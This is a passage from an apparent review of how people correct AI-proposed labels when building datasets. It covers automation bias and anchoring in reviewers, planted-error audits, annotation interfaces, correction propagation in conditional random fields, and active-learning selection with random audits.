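The kind of error mattered much more. People caught 82% of digit errors and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that took an understanding of the annotation rules to spot. On one table, just 21% of people accepted a correct suggestion. To tell that it was correct, they had to know two different ways of counting emissions from electricity.

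Some of the participants had filled in a survey about AI and automation a week earlier. Those who were more sceptical of AI were more accurate. They rejected more correct suggestions than enthusiasts, but the extra errors they caught outweighed this. Attitudes predicted performance better than demographics did. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that making people more sceptical would improve their work.

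The experiment had no group that read the tables without suggestions, so we can't tell how many of the missed errors were due to anchoring or automation bias and how many would have occurred anyway.

### Radiologists, pathologists and family doctors

Experts know the rules better than crowdworkers do, but they are also susceptible to wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a finding is. The radiologists believed that the suggested ratings came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

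| Experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. But these figures overstate the harm of wrong suggestions because they compare them with right ones, which probably helped. The radiologists would also have misrated some of the mammograms with wrong suggestions if they had seen no suggestion at all.

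*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a study in which nine readers each assessed 20 brain scans with and without marks from an AI system. Without AI, inexperienced readers rated harmless scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings. When the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm, they did so in only 7 of 30. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings in both conditions. Experience seems to have protected them, though each group was very small.

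AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which the share of cancers that radiologists detected fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had wrongly indicated that there was no cancer. The radiologists also looked at the cancers less often and for less time, which suggests how a reviewer can overlook a cancer that the AI missed. This is closer to automation bias than to anchoring, because the radiologists looked at the evidence less and so had little chance to weigh it.

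Anchoring is easier to measure when the answer is a number. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, the experts estimated them again with an AI prediction on screen. The usual measure of its influence is

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

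If a pathologist first estimates 40%, sees an AI prediction of 60% and settles on 50%, the weight given to the prediction is 0.5, because the pathologist moved halfway toward it. Using a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the prediction influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate did. The prediction's influence grew under time pressure and was smaller for more experienced experts.

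A weight of 0.5 can be reasonable, since averaging two independent estimates of similar quality usually makes sense, and the experts did become more accurate overall. In about 7% of cases, experts changed a right answer to a wrong one when the model's prediction was wrong, though some of these changes may just reflect inconsistency over two weeks. The averaged answer is more of a problem as training data, because it feeds half of the model's own error back to it.

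Doctors also miss errors in text written by language models. PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a simulation by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care doctors answered 18 patient messages using AI drafts, four of which contained errors. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, the doctors sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe, and 80% agreed that the drafts reduced their mental workload.

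Experts don't always defer to machines, however. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, when the first opinion was wrong, second readers were more likely to overturn it if it came from an AI system than from a person, and the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high. Final accuracy was still lower when the AI read first, at 80.8% against 85.0%, because the AI raised more false alarms.

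### Asking for a first judgment

One remedy is to have people record their own answer before they see the machine's. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted X-rays before and after seeing AI feedback. Correct feedback raised their accuracy by 13.4 points, and incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8 points, or by 9.6 points among students. People can therefore still abandon an answer after recording it. These figures compare people with their own earlier answers, so they don't show whether recording an answer first made the incorrect feedback less persuasive.

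If the answer key is sound, a recorded first answer also lets a developer check whether suggestions improve the labels. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, had 51 high-school students look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays. According to the labels in a public database, seeing the AI's answer led the students to correct 184 wrong answers and change 59 right answers to wrong ones. But the AI had been trained on labels from the same database, so the answer key was not independent of the AI.

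A radiologist and two trainees then graded the X-rays independently and found 23 of them too ambiguous to classify. By the new grades, the AI's answer led the students to correct 61 wrong answers on the other 27 X-rays and change 40 right ones to wrong ones. Most of the apparent benefit had come from the ambiguous X-rays, where the AI moved students' answers towards the database's labels. The new grades aren't necessarily better than those labels, since the three graders often disagreed (kappa was 0.18 on the full five-grade scale). Still, the result resembles Berzak and colleagues' finding that a model looks better when the answer key has the same origin as the model.

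Asking the expert for a first judgment on every item loses the time that correction saves, because the expert has to label everything from scratch. It makes more sense for a small sample or for cases where a missed error would be serious.

### Planted errors and control samples

A developer can estimate how many errors a reviewer misses by planting known errors. Suppose the developer adds 50 wrong labels to a batch and the reviewer catches 30 of them, a catch rate of 60%. If the reviewer also fixed 90 of the model's own errors, the model probably made about 150, and about 60 of those remain. The developer then removes the 20 planted errors that the reviewer missed.

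The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the planted errors match real ones. If Beck and colleagues had planted only digit errors, they would have estimated that people caught 82% of all errors, even though people caught only 31% of those that involved the rules. Missing information is especially easy to overlook. *For the record*, a review of automatic medical note-taking, explains that a reviewer has to recognise what is absent. It also cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in dictated notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

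People who notice an error don't always act on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked ratings of teaching videos by a system of language models. They caught 44% of the planted errors and disputed 10% of the correct outputs. Yet they revised their own ratings only 21% of the time when the system was wrong, and 17% when it was right. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents who classified a breast scan correctly despite a wrong AI estimate still changed the patient's treatment plan to match the estimate in 19.4% of cases. Developers should therefore count the errors that people fix, as well as those they notice.

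Planted errors can't show whether the machine's suggestions caused reviewers to miss errors. To measure that, a developer needs a control sample, in which people label some of the items without seeing a suggestion. If 70% of people label an object "cup" when the machine suggests "cup", but only 60% do so without a suggestion, the suggestion has raised the share by ten percentage points.

*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) makes this comparison for several image collections. The bias was clear in Pascal VOC and for kitchen objects in COCO, but weak or absent in KITTI's driving images. Where there was a bias, a statistical correction reduced it by up to about half. Since the bias varies so much between datasets, a developer can't safely use an estimate from another project.

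Control samples also make good test sets. If people label the test items from scratch, a model can't score well just because reviewers left its mistakes in the answer key. This prevents the harm that Berzak and colleagues' experiment demonstrated most clearly, and experts can still correct proposals for the much larger training set.

Adding more reviewers is less reliable when they are looking for something rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that in these cases reviewers' individual biases carry over into the pooled labels. Asking reviewers for probabilities instead of a yes or no, and then adjusting those probabilities statistically, gave better labels, and models trained on those labels were better at detecting rare events.

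### Machine critics

Another model can point reviewers to likely errors. In 2024, OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to find bugs in code. People who used it wrote more complete critiques than people working alone, and their critiques contained fewer imaginary bugs than the model's own.

Early general-purpose models could find errors in medical reports about as well as many doctors. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test by Gertz and colleagues on 200 radiology reports with planted errors. GPT-4 caught 82.7% of the errors, compared with 89.3% for senior radiologists and 80.0% for less senior doctors. GPT-4 took 3.5 seconds and cost $0.03 per report, while the fastest human took 25.1 seconds and cost $0.42.

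Critics catch more errors together than alone. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors they all missed were omissions, so critics seem to share people's difficulty in noticing what is missing. Litvak didn't count false alarms, though, and if combining critics also combines their false alarms, an expert may spend more time dismissing warnings than fixing errors.

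A critic that finds errors on its own may not help the person who reads its warnings. The *RadCLARE* system checks finished radiology reports for mistakes in meaning and alerts the radiologist. After a hospital introduced it in June 2023, the error rate in finalised reports fell significantly. This before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, but it measures the errors that remained after radiologists had seen the alerts.

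Warnings can create a new kind of automation bias, because reviewers may assume that anything without a warning is correct. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* raises this concern about its visual cues for model uncertainty. A developer could test for this bias by planting errors that the warning system misses and comparing how often reviewers catch them with and without the system.

Critics can be anchored too. According to *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), language models that grade answers are influenced by an earlier score they can see. In a test with numerical scores, neither an explicit warning nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect. It is therefore safer to hide the first model's confidence and the reviewer's verdict from the critic until it has made its own assessment.

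## How interface design changes the work of correcting

Two people can correct the same model's output at very different speeds if they use different tools. In the break-even formula from earlier, r + e · f < s, the tool can change every term. It can make a proposal quicker to check (r), make each error quicker to fix (f), or repair further errors after a single fix, so that the person has fewer to fix (e). It can also speed up labelling from scratch (s), which makes correction harder to justify.

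### Boxes and outlines

Many image datasets mark each object with a bounding box, the smallest rectangle that contains it. The traditional way to draw one is to click on a corner of an imaginary rectangle, drag to the opposite corner, adjust the sides and press "submit". Drawing a box this way took a median of 25.5 seconds, plus 9 seconds to check the result. In *Extreme clicking for efficient object annotation* (2017), Papadopoulos, Uijlings and colleagues asked crowdworkers to click on the object's top, bottom, leftmost and rightmost points instead. This took about 7 seconds, and the boxes were as good as those drawn the old way.

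In extreme clicking, the annotator clicks four points that are visible on the object, whereas the corners of a box usually lie in empty space and have to be imagined. The annotator also does one task instead of switching between three, and the tool moves on after the fourth click without a submit button. The reported fivefold gain compares 7 seconds with the time for drawing and checking combined. Compared with drawing alone, the method is about 3.6 times as fast, and the drawing and checking times come from a different, older study. But the speed held up at scale. *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018) used extreme clicking for 90% of its boxes, at an average of 7.4 seconds each.

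Extreme clicking is a form of direct annotation so fast that correcting proposed boxes can save little time. If making a box takes 7 seconds and checking one takes 9, checking is slower even when every proposal is perfect. A better checking screen might change that, but checking a box has the same drawback as the old way of drawing one, because the annotator has to imagine the ideal box and compare it with the one on screen.

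Detailed outlines, called masks, are slow to draw by hand. For *Segment Anything* (2023), annotators made masks with the help of a model that responded to them in real time, and the researchers retrained the model on these masks. The average time per mask fell from 34 seconds to 14. In the next stage, the model produced some masks by itself and people annotated the remaining objects. The average rose back to 34 seconds because these objects were harder. In the last stage, the model worked without annotators.

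More recent tools build on this model. In *Promptable Foundation Models for SAR Remote Sensing* (2026), a geoscientist took one to three minutes to outline avalanches in a radar image by hand and 5 to 30 seconds with an adapted version of the model. On 25 images outlined both ways, the median speed-up was 60%. The comparison involved only one expert, who may have remembered the images from outlining them the first time.

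Annotation speed doesn't show which tool produces the better model. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (Sporring, 2026) reviews a test in which five people outlined organoids, small lab-grown tissues, with two tools. Both took 0.7 seconds per object. One tool's finished outlines were slightly less accurate (0.72 against 0.76), but its model did better on new images (0.51 against 0.42).

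### Smaller questions

Tools can also save time by changing the order of the work. *SAM 3* (2025) describes a successor to the Segment Anything model that outlines every object matching a phrase, such as the name of a dish. Its developers timed annotators on the same images and phrases under four workflows. The last column assumes that 88.5% of phrases match nothing in the image, the share in their main dataset.

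| Workflow | Phrase matches something | Phrase matches nothing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline from scratch | 236 s | 71 s | 90 s |
| Fix proposed outlines | 205 s | 70 s | 86 s |
| Check the outlines, check for missing objects, then correct | 207 s | 30 s | 50 s |
| The same, with AI doing both checks | 152 s | 6 s | 23 s |

Giving people proposals to fix saved only 4 seconds. Splitting the job into separate steps saved another 36 seconds, even though the proposals came from the same model. All of that second saving came from phrases that match nothing, probably because a person can reject a bad proposal without starting to edit it. Splitting the job made no difference when there was something to outline.

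The AI checkers halved the time again. They were about as accurate as human checkers, so the developers expect similar quality. However, a person may never see a wrong outline that the AI approves.

For video, splitting up the work made it slower. Annotators took 3,221 seconds per phrase with proposals and separate checks, compared with 2,307 from scratch. They found 9% more objects with the split process, but the time per object still rose by about 27%. The extra time could be worthwhile if missing objects would spoil the dataset.

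Looking at an output takes time even when the person changes nothing. Sporring describes a study by Benenson and colleagues in which annotators corrected masks in three rounds, with up to four clicks per round. Annotators took about four seconds to decide that no click was needed. Later rounds took longer, which fits the idea that small errors are harder to find. A developer who measured effort in clicks would leave out those four seconds.

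When accepting takes one click and rejecting takes more work, the tool biases people towards accepting. The experiment with emissions tables found this effect when people had to type a replacement.

How items are grouped also matters. Papadopoulos and colleagues showed annotators ten images in a row with the same kind of object, so they didn't have to read a new instruction for each image.

### Highlighting likely errors

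A tool that can identify the doubtful parts of an output can direct the expert to them. *Interactive Information Extraction with Constrained Conditional Random Fields* (Kristjansson, Culotta and colleagues, 2004) describes a system that copies contact details from emails and web pages into a form. The system colours doubtful fields and offers other candidates in drop-down menus.

The system uses a conditional random field, a model that gives a probability to every complete way of labelling a text. Suppose a record begins "Charles Stanley, 12 Mill Road". Taking only the name, with invented probabilities, the model might produce this:

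| "Charles" | "Stanley" | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| First name | Last name | 0.70 |
| Last name | First name | 0.24 |
| First name | First name | 0.04 |
| Last name | Last name | 0.02 |

The tool fills in the form using the top row. To calculate its confidence that "Charles" is the first name, it adds the probabilities of all the rows where "Charles" is the first name, 0.70 + 0.04 = 0.74.

In a test on about 656 real contact records, 276 contained at least one error. The field with the lowest confidence was wrong in 226 of those, whereas a randomly chosen field would have been wrong in only 80. But most records had no errors, so a tool that highlighted the lowest-confidence field in every record would raise a false alarm about two times in three. Highlighting only fields below a confidence threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more errors.

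Two translation studies tested whether highlighting likely errors helps people, with different results. In *TranslationCorrect*, Wasti, Hung and colleagues (2025) asked 12 volunteers to mark errors in machine translations, using either a spreadsheet or a purpose-built tool. Without highlights, the tool's better layout reduced frustration from 3.50 to 1.83 but left mental demand about the same (4.10 with the spreadsheet, 4.17 with the tool). Mental demand fell to 2.92 when the tool highlighted likely errors using XCOMET, a translation-quality model, and to 2.67 when a language model highlighted and explained them. Each person marked only two sentences under each condition, and the lower demand ratings could also mean that people trusted the highlights instead of looking for errors themselves.

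In a larger study, *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), 24 professional translators corrected machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. Some worked without highlights, while others saw highlights based on XCOMET, on the translation model's own uncertainty, or on which words other professionals had changed. No kind of highlight made translators consistently faster. Compared with their own speed without highlights, two-thirds of the translators who had used them were slower on biomedical texts, by up to a factor of two, and two-thirds were faster on social media posts. Sarti and colleagues suspect that translators stop to check terminology when a medical term is highlighted, but can fix problems of style quickly.

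The researchers had planted 13 serious errors, such as reversed numbers, and translators with highlights fixed 16–20% more of them. Most translators still felt that the highlights hadn't helped them find errors, and some found them distracting.

The tasks explain some of the difference between the studies. The volunteers had to mark errors, so correct highlights completed much of their task. The professionals were responsible for the whole translation and still had to read every sentence. The effect of highlights also differed by language. Translators into Italian edited more than twice as much text with highlights as without, while translators into Dutch edited about a third less. With three translators per condition in each language, individual habits could account for much of this difference.

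### How one fix can repair several errors

Suppose "Stanley" is actually the first name in the record above. An ordinary form has two wrong fields, and the user has to fix both. In the system that Kristjansson and colleagues built, fixing one is enough:

1. The user drags "Stanley" into the first-name box.
2. The program rules out every labelling in which "Stanley" is anything else. Only the second and third rows of the table remain.
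3. The program finds the most likely labelling among those that remain. The second row now has a probability of 0.24 / 0.28, or about 86%.
4. "Charles" moves to the last-name box. The address stays as it was, unless the change of name makes a different reading of it more likely.

This effect, called correction propagation, depends on the model treating neighbouring labels as related. If the model labelled each word separately, the fix to "Stanley" would have no effect on "Charles".

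A real record has too many possible labellings to list. With 25 kinds of field and 12 words, there are about 60 quadrillion. The program therefore uses the Viterbi algorithm, which works through the text one word at a time. For each word and each possible label y, it stores δ, the score of the best labelling so far that ends in y:

δₜ₊₁(y) = max over y′ of [ δₜ(y′) · exp(Σ λₖ fₖ(y′, y, x, t)) ].

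Here y′ is the label of the previous word, x is the text, and each fₖ is a clue, such as whether the word is on a list of common first names. The learned weight λₖ reflects how much the clue counts. After the last word, the program picks the best final score and traces back the labels that led to it. After a correction, it sets δ to zero for every label that contradicts the user and runs the algorithm again. Because the program traces back from the end, a fix can change labels before and after it.

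Kristjansson and colleagues used simulated users to count the actions needed to complete a record. Filling in the form by hand took 6.31 actions on average, correcting the model's version took 0.73, and correcting with propagation took 0.63. Nearly all the saving came from filling in the form automatically. Propagation can help only when a record has at least two errors, and most had none. In records with errors in two or more fields, one correction removed 23% of the errors among the remaining words.

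These counts leave out the time spent reading the record and looking for errors. Simulated users can also be more efficient than real ones. Sporring cites a study that modelled where people click in image tools, based on more than 475,000 recorded clicks. The tools needed about 5–29% more of these realistic clicks than conventional simulated clicks to reach the same accuracy.

Which error the user fixes first also matters, because one fix can propagate and correct other errors automatically. Culotta, Kristjansson and colleagues (2006), in *Corrective Feedback and Persistent Learning for Information Extraction*, found that starting with the least confident field is a poor way to get this propagation. Such a field changes with only a little evidence, so fixing a more confident error nearby may change it automatically. They scored ways of choosing the error from 0%, for the least propagation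 a single fix could achieve, to 100%, for the most. Picking the least confident error scored 54%, while picking the error whose field was most informative about the rest of the record scored 88%. But the most informative field in a record is often correct, so a tool that always pointed to it would waste the user's time.

A dataset should record a user's correction differently from the changes the model propagates from it, unless the user looks at the updated form and accepts it. The user confirmed that "Stanley" is the first name, but "Charles" as the last name is still the model's inference. If both labels are recorded the same way, a wrong inference counts as an expert's answer.

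### From one record to many

Newer tools apply a correction to more than one record. In *SAM 2* (2024), a model tracks an object's outline from one video frame to the next, so people don't have to outline it in each frame. Annotation took 37.8 seconds per frame when people worked frame by frame and 4.5 seconds with the full model.

The annotation tool in *Towards Spatio-Temporal World Scene Graph Generation from Monocular Videos* (2026) does something similar without a model. One button copies an object's labels to all later frames, and another copies the labels from the first frame to every frame. This is quick when nothing changes during the video, but it also copies any mistakes in the labels.

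*Explainable Human-in-the-Loop Segmentation via Critic Feedback Signals* (2025) presents a system that spreads corrections between images. After a person corrects a region, the system finds others with similar colours and textures and applies the same correction to them. The method relies on similar-looking regions having the same label, but in the cases experts find hardest, they often don't.

*ReforMe* (2026) lets users change a few values in a document by hand and ask the system to treat the rest the same way. Participants rated their effort at 3.42 on average, compared with 4.92 for the same kind of work in a chatbot. They found the propagation of their edits useful but disagreed about whether it reduced repetitive corrections.

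Even when an AI drafts the changes that follow from an edit, checking them can be slow. *What Else Needs Fixing?* (2026) concerns requests to revise one part of an AI-generated document when other parts have to change as well. For the test set, Claude Code drafted all the changes for each of 150 requests, and one person reviewed the drafts. The reviewer revised only 23 of them, but reviewing and double-checking took more than 32 hours, or about 13 minutes per request.

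### Offering alternatives

Picking the right answer from a short list can be easier than repairing a wrong one. If the screen showed the top two rows of the name table, the user could fix both names with one click. The list saves more work when the user would otherwise have to drag the start and end of a field to the right words.

Culotta and colleagues used simulated annotators to test a correction tool that showed the k most likely labellings of a record. If none was right, the annotator fixed the type of any field that had the right boundaries, and the model used those fixes to produce k new labellings. The annotator adjusted boundaries by hand only if none of those was right either.

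| Labellings shown | Actions per record |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.97 |
| 2 | 2.58 |
| 3 | 2.41 |
| 4 | 2.34 |

With four labellings, the annotator needed 21% fewer actions and 42% fewer boundary adjustments than with ordinary correction to train an equally accurate model. With one labelling, there was almost no gain.

But the test did not count the time spent reading the list. Going from three labellings to four saves 0.07 actions per record. If an action takes five seconds, that is about a third of a second, and few people could read another version of a contact record in that time. Two or three alternatives are probably enough unless the outputs are very short. A list of plausible answers may also keep the expert from thinking of one that isn't on it, an effect that can't be measured with simulated annotators.

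### Moving effort between mind and body

In robotics, the control device has a similar influence. In *How Should We Teach Robots?*, Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to demonstrate three tasks to a robot arm by guiding it with their hands, using a joystick, or making hand gestures in front of a sensor. The robot then replayed each demonstration. The table shows the easiest and hardest tasks. Participants gave their ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

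| Measure | Guiding by hand | Joystick | Gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 1.71 | 3.86 | 3.71 |
| Frustration | 2.14 | 3.57 | 3.00 |
| Picking up a peg: time | 17.4 s | 26.1 s | 38.2 s |
| Picking up a peg: successful replays | 88.0% | 99.2% | 92.7% |
| Wrapping a cable: time | 24.0 s | 65.3 s | 74.8 s |
| Wrapping a cable: successful replays | 58.1% | 53.1% | 48.8% |

The joystick was the least physically demanding device, but people had to break each movement down into separate shifts and turns and remember which button did what. It still had the best results for picking up a peg, which needs little turning of the wrist. On the cable task, it took almost three times as long as guiding the arm by hand.

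*DexDirect* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same trade-off with a robot that has fingers. The operator moves the robot's arm with one hand, using a handle on its wrist, while a webcam tracks the other hand and the robot's fingers copy it. Ten people compared this system with TeleDex, in which they steered the arm by moving a phone, and AnyTeleop, in which a camera tracked their arm. The robot, finger control and tasks stayed the same, and the order of the devices varied.

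People collected 3.2 times as many successful demonstrations with DexDirect as with TeleDex, and 17.2 times as many as with AnyTeleop. The second figure is high partly because nobody completed two of the five tasks with AnyTeleop. When unplugging a USB device, people succeeded 95% of the time with DexDirect, 81% with TeleDex and 39% with AnyTeleop. DexDirect also reduced mental demand, effort and frustration, but increased physical demand.

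Each person did only about 11 minutes of timed work with each device, after a minute of practice per task. Over a whole day, fatigue might reduce the advantage of pushing the robot arm by hand, and practice might make the other devices less confusing. The better choice also depends on the operator, since someone with limited strength or in another building can't push the arm.

### Several kinds of feedback in one tool

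Differences between tools make it hard to compare kinds of feedback. If one team finds that corrections are tiring and another finds that comparisons are easy, the second team may simply have had a better screen. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-Blender*, built an open-source program for testing several kinds of feedback under the same conditions. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a system learns a reward from people's judgments.)

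The program shows recorded behaviour, such as an agent playing a game, and the researcher chooses which kinds of feedback people can give. They can rate an episode with a slider, drag several episodes into order of preference, correct an action, demonstrate the task or mark important features. The recordings can come from agents of different skill, so researchers can test whether a kind of feedback becomes easier to give or more reliable as the agent improves.

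A translator then converts every response into a common format. It records whether the feedback refers to a single moment, a segment or a whole episode, whether it concerns specific behaviour or a general feature, and whether it evaluates, instructs or describes. It also stores details such as the time and the user. A reward model can use a correction as a direct instruction or as a comparison in which the corrected behaviour ranks above the original, so researchers can try both on the same data.

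Metz and colleagues list three influences on feedback quality that such experiments could separate: the kind of feedback, the task and the agent's stage of training. They expect the effects of a person's knowledge and of mental demand to be harder to isolate, because these are linked to other influences. Their paper presents the tool and proposes experiments but reports no results from human participants. Their later test of six kinds of feedback used simulated teachers.

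A shared program removes many differences between studies, but each kind of feedback still needs its own controls. A good slider is easy to build, but a good control for correcting a robot's movement is much harder to design. If people found corrections tiring in such a program, researchers would have to try at least one other correction control before concluding that correcting is itself tiring.

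## Choosing which items an expert sees

Better tools save time on each item. A developer can also save an expert's time by choosing which items to put in front of them. In active learning, the learning system makes that choice, usually in a loop:

1. The developer trains a model on a small set of labelled items.
2. The model scores every item in the unlabelled pool by how useful its label is likely to be.
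3. The expert labels the items with the highest scores.
4. The developer retrains the model with the new labels and returns to step 2, until the money runs out or the model is good enough.

The project on medieval Latin inventories ran a similar loop but drew each batch at random.

In theory, choosing which items to label can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. In the earlier task, finding the cut-off on a scale from 0 to 1 to within a thousandth takes about 1,000 labels on random points. A learner that always requests a label for the midpoint of the remaining range needs only ten, because each label halves the range and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Real tasks are rarely this simple, and a single wrong label would make this learner permanently discard the half that contains the cut-off.

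### Uncertainty and disagreement

Uncertainty sampling picks the items on which the model is least sure. A common measure is entropy,

H = −Σ p · log₂ p,

where the sum runs over the possible labels and p is the probability that the model gives to each. With two labels, entropy is 1 when the model gives both a probability of 50%, and it approaches 0 as the model becomes certain.

Query by committee trains several models on the same labels and picks the items on which they disagree. Suppose four models estimate the probability of an effusion on three chest X-rays:

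| Scan | Four estimates | Average | Entropy of the average | Votes for "effusion" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98, 0.97, 0.99, 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.141 | 4 of 4 |
| B | 0.52, 0.51, 0.53, 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.999 | 4 of 4 |
| C | 0.95, 0.90, 0.15, 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.993 | 2 of 4 |

Uncertainty sampling based on the average would pick scan B, just ahead of C, while query by committee would pick C. Scan B may be too blurred for anyone to read, so the expert's label could be little better than a guess. On scan C, two of the models must be wrong, and the expert's label would show which two.

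### Fewer labels can take longer

The number of labels that active learning needs is a poor guide to the expert's workload, though researchers often judge the method by it, because items that are hard for a model are often slow for a person too. Long sentences, for example, have more places where a model's predictions can be uncertain. According to the timing formula from the study of part-of-speech tagging, correcting a 40-word sentence with six wrong tags takes about 197 seconds, and a ten-word sentence with one wrong tag takes about 56. A selection rule that replaced a set of these short sentences with half as many of the long ones would therefore make the work take about 76% longer.

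Settles, Craven and Friedland (2008) measured how long annotation takes in *Active Learning with Real Annotation Costs*. News articles took 492 seconds each on average, with a standard deviation of 593 seconds. Since times can't be negative, a standard deviation larger than the average means that a minority of articles took very long. In another task, labelling a single sentence took 7.6 seconds on average. Times also differed between annotators. A second model could partly predict how long an item would take.

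One remedy is to divide each item's usefulness by its predicted annotation time. A scan with an entropy of 0.60 that needs 30 seconds would then come before one with an entropy of 0.99 that needs 120, because it offers more than twice as much entropy per second. But when Settles and colleagues used this rule on their language tasks, it did not reliably reduce the total annotation time needed for training. One likely reason is that the features that make an item slow to annotate, such as length and complexity, also make it informative, so the rule favours short items that add little to training. It also favours any item whose annotation time the time-prediction model has underestimated.

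### Stopping the expert early

A learner can also control the cost of a label by limiting how much of the item the expert reads. Ramirez-Loaiza, Culotta and Bilgic (2013), in *Towards Anytime Active Learning*, proposed interrupting the expert after the first k words of a document and asking for a best guess. Their system looks at many documents and many values of k, and picks the combination with the highest

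VOI − λ · C.

Here C is the cost, which is set equal to k, and VOI (value of information) is the expected fall in the classifier's error. To estimate VOI, the system retrains the classifier once with each possible label and averages the resulting errors, weighting each by how likely that label is given the first k words. The parameter λ converts words into error. If λ is 0.0001, reading 100 words is worthwhile only if it is expected to lower the error by at least one percentage point. The expert sees only the first k words, but the whole document goes into the training set.

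When an expert labeled movie reviews from only their first ten words, the classifier reached 65% accuracy after the expert had read 5,000 words. With full reviews, the expert had to read 25,000 words for the classifier to reach the same accuracy. The expert labeled only 70% of the ten-word openings correctly, more than 15 points below their accuracy on full reviews, but the larger number of labels made up for the errors. For messages about aviation and cars, ten words were too few and 50 worked best. Letting the system choose how many words to show from each document worked about as well as a good fixed length, which is useful because nobody knows the best length in advance.

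These experiments used another classifier as the "expert" and measured effort only by the number of words. A person also needs time to open each document and record an answer. At four words per second plus five seconds per document, reading 500 openings would take about 63 minutes and reading 105 average-length reviews about 113, so the advantage of reading only openings shrinks from fivefold to less than twofold. An accuracy of 65% is also a low target when guessing gets half the reviews right. A much more accurate classifier may need cleaner labels, and Ramirez-Loaiza and colleagues found that longer excerpts worked better with larger budgets.

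### Choosing outputs for correction

In the partial correction protocol, the program draws its queries at random and the expert never makes a mistake. Dasgupta and Tosh (2018), in *Structural query-by-committee*, dropped both conditions. Their learner gives a weight to every candidate structure, such as every way of sorting a set of animals into groups. Each round then works as follows:

1. The learner draws one candidate to show the expert, with heavier candidates more likely to come up.
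2. It draws a small random snapshot, such as five animals, and two more candidates in the same way.
3. It works out the share of the snapshot's pairs on which those two candidates disagree, and uses the snapshot with that probability. Otherwise it returns to step 2.
4. The expert sees how the first candidate groups the snapshot, and corrects or confirms at least one part.
5. The learner multiplies the weight of every candidate that contradicts the expert by e^(−β), then rescales the weights.

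Suppose the snapshot contains a zebra, a giraffe, a dolphin, a whale and a seal. One candidate groups the dolphin with the zebra and giraffe, and the other groups it with the whale and seal. They disagree on four of the ten pairs, all involving the dolphin, so the learner asks the expert about the snapshot with a probability of 40%. If it asked whenever two candidates differed at all, it would spend much of the expert's time on minor details.

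The number β controls how much weight a candidate loses when a correction contradicts it. At β = 1, a contradicted candidate keeps about 37% of its weight before rescaling, so one mistaken correction can't eliminate the right answer. Dasgupta and Tosh proved that the weight on the true structure approaches 1 if the number of candidates is finite and β is small enough for the amount of error. Their proof also requires the expert to give the right answer to each small question more often than any particular wrong one, and to have some minimum chance of addressing an error when a snapshot contains any. Anchoring could violate the first requirement, because an expert who usually confirms the same wrong suggestion repeatedly pushes the weights in the wrong direction.

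The experiments used simulated feedback. In tests on sorting wines, irises and handwritten digits into groups, the method showed snapshots of ten items and received a random correction, while the comparison method received feedback on random pairs. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of choosing snapshots from the effect of correcting errors. A further test isolated the effect of choosing items. In that test, a handwritten-digit classifier reached the same error with labels on 1,250 chosen items as with labels on 2,500 random ones. But those were ordinary labels, so the test doesn't measure the benefit of choosing outputs to correct.

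### Confident errors and the random audit

Scan A in the table would never reach the expert, because all four models predict an effusion with high confidence, but they could all be wrong. If most of the effusions in the training set came from patients with a drainage tube in the chest, the models may have learned to recognise the tube. They would then still predict an effusion with high confidence after the tube had drained all the fluid. Adding more models to the committee doesn't help if they all learned from the same scans.

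The same problem affects corrections. If a developer sends experts only the drafts the model is uncertain about and keeps the rest as training data, the model's confident errors enter the dataset as correct answers, and retraining makes the model even more confident in them.

To estimate how many errors the selection rule missed, the developer can draw a random audit sample from the items it skipped and have an expert check them. Suppose a model labels 10,000 scans and an expert reviews the 1,000 with the least certain labels. The developer then draws 300 of the other 9,000 at random, and the expert finds six wrong labels, or 2%. That suggests about 180 errors among the 9,000, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 80 to 390. Even if the expert had found no errors in the sample, there could plausibly be up to about 90 among the 9,000.

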